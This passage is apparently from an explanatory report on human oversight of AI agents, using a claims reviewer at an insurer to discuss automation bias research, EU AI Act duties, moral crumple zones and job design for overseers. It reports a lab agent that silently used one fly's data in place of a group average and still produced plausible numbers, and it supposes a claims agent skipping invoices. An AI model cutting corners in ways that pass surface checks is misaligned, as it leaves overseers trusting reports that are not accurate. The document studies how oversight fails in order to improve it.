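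The user in these stories never saw the AI's plan before it acted. A claims reviewer does see the proposal, and signing it could make her look more like someone who chose the means. But how people describe the system may also matter. When Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the user's rating as a cause fell to 25.0, although the user had done nothing different. Outsiders might therefore see the reviewer as less of a cause when a decision passes through seven agents, as at Allianz, than when they attribute it to a single "AI".

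Observers can also overestimate how much a reviewer contributed to an outcome. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), 30 students did the factory task while 30 others watched them. The two groups gave similar ratings overall. But those doing the task tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limits, while those watching made too little allowance for what the system could do. Douer and Meyer had seen something similar in a factory control room, where managers held operators more responsible for failures than the operators' actual contribution justified. Their later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), develops measures of responsibility for single past events, which could give an investigator firmer evidence than either side's impression.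 Without such measures, a reviewer could be right to feel that she had little influence over a decision and still get most of the blame for it.

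## What this implies for people who must own AI-assisted decisions

Telling a reviewer in that position to take her signature more seriously would achieve little, since she may already do so. Her options before signing depend on how the insurer has set up her job. Researchers have begun to describe what that job demands when the AI system is an agent.

### What overseers of agents do now

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, divides oversight into three practices. Before an agent starts, people steer it by giving it instructions and limits. While it runs, they monitor it and approve certain steps. Afterwards, they audit what it did. Auditing gets the most attention, and its simplest form is checking the final output, which is roughly what a claims reviewer does with a summary.

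Such a check can miss a flawed method, as one of their cases shows. A biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average the speeds for each fly, then average across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all, but its final numbers still fell within the accepted range because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The team found the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps. A claims agent could likewise propose a reasonable payment after reading one invoice out of three. A reviewer who checked only whether the amount looked normal would approve it, and on the next claim the agent might skip invoices that affect the payment.

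Reviewing the steps an AI system took can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They argue that overseers need to know what a system can do, see what it is doing, control it and step in before a mistake becomes serious. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided ways to step in, such as approval prompts, and neglected the knowledge and visibility overseers need to decide when to use them.

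Frequent prompts can also wear people down. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They add that people who hand over a task for long enough may lose the skill to judge it. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older automation, so it is better evidence that these risks exist than of how large they are in offices that use agents.

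*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes. Its 36 participants, who all knew some Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

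One hidden defect made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far people got in the 71 tasks with a hidden defect and a recorded result.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
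| Made general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In most of the failures, people did some extra checking but did not check the right thing. They also rarely knew they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

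An obvious failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference could easily be smaller than it looks. If the difference is real, a good agent is harder to oversee because its overseer sees few reminders that it can be wrong.

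The overall success rate of 39% doesn't carry over to other work. It ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. A reviewer with a real claimant might try harder, but she would also have more files to review.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain listed uses, such as credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires companies that supply these systems to build them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

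The organisation that uses the system has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months where it controls them. If it has reason to think that normal use of the system creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend that use and inform the supplier or distributor and the authorities.

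Both articles place their duties on companies and other organisations rather than on the overseer personally. Neither sets a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that an overseer should catch. An insurer could give its reviewers a course, a stop button and a written statement of their authority, and still leave them too little time to use any of these. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as the "necessary support".

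None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the dates and reports that only one of those standards had appeared by then.

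The claims reviewer may not benefit from these duties even after 2027. In its guide to them, the law firm Taylor Wessing names one insurance use, which is assessing risk and setting prices for life and health cover. That does not obviously include deciding whether to pay a claim for a damaged car. She may therefore get what Article 26 would require for a high-risk system only if her employer chooses to provide it.

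### Whether feeling responsible improves checking

People worry that exposure to AI agents makes overseers feel less responsible, and they assume that overseers who feel less responsible check less well. Most experiments relevant to that assumption changed how accountable people were rather than how responsible they felt. Accountability is also easier for an employer to change.

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and several colleagues studied automation bias. In one experiment (Skitka, *Automation*), 80 students did a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew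 that their gauges were always right and the aid was not. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid still gave more correct responses (88.67 against 83.68). An employer can therefore have good reasons to introduce automation even if it makes people worse at catching its mistakes.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* that accountability could reduce this bias. In a fuller experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what students were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. This suggests that the effect of accountability depends on what people expect to answer for. An insurer that audits reviewers on files closed per hour, for example, holds them accountable for speed, which competes with careful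 reading.

The result was less clear with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they were accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

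Of these findings, the one about pilots comes closest to the last step of the chain, because it concerns how accountable the pilots felt and not just what the researchers told them. But it is weak evidence that feeling accountable makes pilots check their instruments. The researchers found the link by looking through the data afterwards, and a conscientious pilot may do both without one causing the other. Telling pilots they were accountable had no effect, perhaps because they already answer for their flying. The same could be true of a reviewer who has worked under audit for ten years.

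In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. The sample was small, and Wilkins notes in a thesis that little research has tested whether findings about accountability between people apply to work with automation. The aids in these experiments also gave short instructions, whereas an agent can give reasons, which a reviewer who has to justify her decision could simply repeat.

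Accountability also has to take the right form to improve judgement. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce bias, increase it or make no difference. It led to more self-critical thinking mainly when people knew about it before forming an opinion and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. The audience also had to be well informed, care about accuracy and how people reached their decisions, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People who learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves tend to look for ways to defend the decision.

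If the reviewer knows that her manager wants files closed quickly, being accountable to him may lead her to approve more of them. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, similarly found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. Hall and colleagues list other drawbacks of accountability, including wasted resources and worse outcomes for employees with an abusive boss.

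Even a reviewer with the right motives needs to know what to look for. In the coding study, self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but skill very likely makes a difference. The last step of the chain is therefore plausible but incomplete. Feeling responsible may lead someone to open the file, but she will still miss the error if she doesn't know which dates to compare.

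### Taking the blame for someone else's system

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for when a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little power to control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the human operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

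Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the plant sent a valve the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although the designers had built a panel that misled them.

Passi and Singh think that users of agents risk the same treatment. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because the agent would ask permission before important actions and they could stop it at any time. If something goes wrong, a user who gave permission looks like the person who decided, even though she may have had no practical way to find out what she was permitting.

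A person can be in a moral crumple zone whether or not she feels responsible. A conscientious reviewer may blame herself for an error she could not have seen, which is unfair to her and makes it less likely that anyone will look for the real cause. Another may correctly feel that she is hardly responsible at all.

To judge whether a reviewer is right to feel less responsible, it helps to ask what a careful, competent colleague would have done in her place. If the agent left an invoice out of the summary and the software gave her no access to the original documents, the colleague would have signed too, so she is right to feel less responsible. If she could easily open the documents and had time to read them, the colleague would probably have found the invoice, and the same feeling would be an excuse.

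Many real cases fall between these. Suppose she could open the documents for any file but had time to open them for only one in ten. She can't reasonably answer for every error in the files she didn't open, but she can answer for how she chose which ones to open and whether she told her manager that most went out unread. If she did tell her manager, the manager can answer for what happened next.

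Responsibility can also begin before the agent reads a claim. Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge of an agent set its rules, limits and values in advance, along with the conditions under which it must hand a case to a human. She then inspects the results and revises the rules. On their account, she is answerable for what the agent does because she could take precautions when setting the rules. At an insurer, this person is unlikely to be the claims reviewer. If a department head decided that payments under €500 need no review, questions about a wrong payment of €400 should go to the department head.

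Baum and colleagues recognise the objection that writing rules in advance may give only an illusion of control. A rule can be badly written, the system may translate it wrongly or fail to follow it, and the later inspection may miss the failure. The department head would need evidence that the agent follows the limit, such as a regular sample of payments just above and below it.

An accurate sense of having little responsibility can still do harm. A reviewer who has correctly concluded that her checks change nothing may stop making them, and may not start again when her role gives her more control. Her employer should treat what she says about feeling little responsibility as information about the job. Trying to make her feel more responsible without giving her more control would only make her feelings less accurate.

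### Designing the reviewer's job

A reviewer who disagrees with an agent needs options besides approval. She might correct the amount, ask the claimant for a document, or pass the file to a specialist. There is fairly good evidence that having options affects how responsible people feel, since people who oversaw a drone felt much less responsible when the system left them only one action. There is no comparable evidence that more options help people catch errors. The effort each option takes probably matters too. If approval takes one click and a correction takes a two-page form, she will seldom make corrections.

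Giving reviewers enough time and information has more direct support, though little of it is experimental. In the coding study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that gap must be the time it took to repair the defect, so the figures don't show that five extra minutes would have helped. But a reviewer clearly can't compare a summary with documents she has no time to open.

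More information is not always better, as the 7,230-word log shows. Passi and Singh recommend showing the few signs that would reveal an important failure while someone can still act. The biologists had such a sign in another task, where an agent classified the leg movements of walking flies. The lead researcher plotted the positions of a left and a right leg, which should move alternately, so a glance at the two lines could show whether something had gone badly wrong. For a claim, the equivalent might be the date of the damage, the policy's start date and the invoice total, each copied directly from the original document and placed beside the agent's figures. This is a sensible inference from fieldwork, and insurers could easily test it.

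The biologists' example also shows the limits of such signs. If the agent shifted every label by one video frame, because two programming languages start counting from different numbers, the plot would still look right. Some errors will get past any quick check, so somebody has to examine a sample of files in full.

Authority to stop the system matters when the agent makes the same mistake across many files. A reviewer who notices that it has misread a new invoice format can reject the ten claims in front of her, but not the hundreds that have gone to colleagues or straight to payment. None of the experiments described here tested giving reviewers this authority, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on the principle behind the EU's rules. She would also have to be able to use it without penalty. If her bonus depends on the number of files she closes, it shrinks with every hour that the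 system is down.

The insurer should also name a person who must justify how the decision was made. Of the four measures, this one has the best experimental support for reducing automation errors, but the experiments were small, used older systems and mostly tested students. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest how to do it. The reviewer should know before she opens a file that an auditor may ask about it. The auditor should understand claims, care about accuracy and have no stake in whether the insurer pays. He should ask which documents she looked at and why they convinced her, however the decision turned out.

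*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how organisations evaluate their staff, reviews experiments that favour questions about process, but points to blind spots in that research. One danger is that the process becomes a form to fill in, and agents make this worse because they can do the filling in. The insurer could guard against this by having reviewers note their own reasons on a sample of files before they see the agent's recommendation. That would also give reviewers practice at the skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear they will lose.

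The person named as responsible should have had enough control to answer for what happened. That may be the reviewer for a single file, but it is her manager for the number of files she gets, and whoever set the agent's limits for those limits. Even with good records, naming only the reviewer would make her a moral crumple zone, meaning that she would take the blame for failures she had little control over.

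Two popular remedies, adding a second reviewer and training people about automation bias, look weaker. Skitka's report also covers an experiment in which pairs of students were just as likely as students working alone to miss events that the automation had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss events. The result for pairs suggests that an insurer shouldn't expect much from a colleague who sits beside the reviewer and looks at the same screen. Two people who check a file separately may do better, but the experiment didn't test this. The AI Act requires separate checks by at least two people before anyone acts on certain biometric identifications, with exceptions for areas such as policing.

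### Whether to avoid talk of minds as mechanisms

The evidence gives employers little reason to keep mechanistic ideas out of training courses for fear of making people careless. Instructors have little reason to avoid comparing the agent's network to a brain, or to stop a discussion about whether human judgement is also computation. Reading arguments against free will has not reliably changed people's conduct, even though those arguments were far more direct than anything a software course would include.

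Avoiding discussion of how AI agents work would also make oversight harder, because overseers need frank explanations to understand what a system can and can't do. A reviewer who knows that an agent can produce a fluent summary without having read every page has a reason to open the file. If her employer seems nervous about such discussions, she may ask fewer questions.

Managers should be more careful about telling a reviewer that her own reasoning makes no difference. A manager who says "The system has already decided, you just need to click" is telling her this, without mentioning neurons or free will. People seem to excuse someone whose reasoning is bypassed, although most of the research asked about imaginary people. The manager should stop saying this if it is false, but if it is true, better wording won't help, and the insurer should either let the reviewer actually decide or take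 her name off the decision.

This advice could change if researchers followed overseers for several years and found that their sense of responsibility and the quality of their oversight declined together. Employers can measure the quality of oversight without waiting for such a study.

### An example with planted errors

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an insurer plants ten errors among the 200 files that its AI agent prepares for a reviewer in one week. The insurer has told reviewers that it sometimes does this, and it blocks any wrong payment before the money leaves. The reviewer catches three of the ten errors. At the end of the week, she rates her agreement with the statement "The decisions I signed are mine to answer for" at 6 out of 7.

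Her rating of 6 suggests that she doesn't see her signature as a formality, so a campaign to make her feel more responsible has little left to improve. But she may have given the answer she thought her employer wanted. Either way, the rating doesn't measure what she does with a file.

The catch rate is useful but less precise than it seems. With only ten planted errors, three catches are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so the insurer can't conclude that she is worse than a colleague who caught five. The insurer also needs to know how often she rejects correct proposals, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all ten errors. If she rejected six of the 190 correct ones, or about 3%, she isn't rejecting proposals indiscriminately.

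Sorting the errors by where she could have seen them is more informative.

| Where the error was visible | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's summary | 4 | 3 |
| Only in the original documents | 6 | 0 |

She seems to read the summaries well and to miss whatever they leave out. The software's log supports this, since she opened the original documents for 10 of the 200 files, and none of the six were among them. She had five hours for the batch, or 1.5 minutes per file. Checking a file against its documents takes six minutes, so checking every file would have taken 20 hours.

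Her chance of catching an error that is visible only in the documents is roughly

share of files she opens × chance of noticing the error once the file is open

If she notices 80% of such errors when she opens a file, then opening 5% of the files gives her a 4% chance of catching any given error. If she skipped the summaries and spent all five hours on full checks, she could open 50 files, or 25%, and her chance would rise to only 20%. Being more conscientious would not raise it much further unless she could tell which files to open.

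The insurer could change this by giving her fewer files or more hours, or by having the software pick out the riskier claims for a full check. It could also put the relevant lines of the original invoice beside the agent's figures. If that cut a full check to 1.5 minutes, she could check all 200 files in her five hours, and her chance of catching a hidden error would rise to 80%.

It should then repeat the test with new errors of the same kinds. Catching eight of ten would be encouraging, but for one person the change from three to eight narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = .07). With twenty reviewers and 200 planted errors in each round, the insurer could be much more confident in the result, especially if some reviewers kept the old screen for comparison.

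If she still caught only three, the insurer could return the missed files to her and ask her to find the errors with no time limit. If she couldn't find them, she would need training. If she found them easily, the problem would more likely be fatigue, the pace of work or the lack of a reason to look closely. An auditor's questions about her process might give her that reason.

The insurer could also ask her how thoroughly she checked particular files. In the coding study, people's confidence hardly differed between the defects they caught and the ones they missed, but they rated their own thoroughness higher for the ones they caught (4.14 out of 5, against 3.49). These ratings were informative when researchers compared the same person's answers with each other, but much less so when they compared different people. If a reviewer who usually answers 5 gives a 3, the insurer would have a reason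 to look at that file again.

The insurer could learn more from a low responsibility rating. If she had answered 2 and caught the same three errors, the insurer should first ask whether she was right to feel so little responsibility, given that she had time to open so few of the documents. If she had answered 2 and caught nine, it might want to find out why she felt so detached, but it would have no reason to doubt her checking. If the new screen raised her catches from three to eight while her rating fell from 6 to 5, the insurer should keep the screen.
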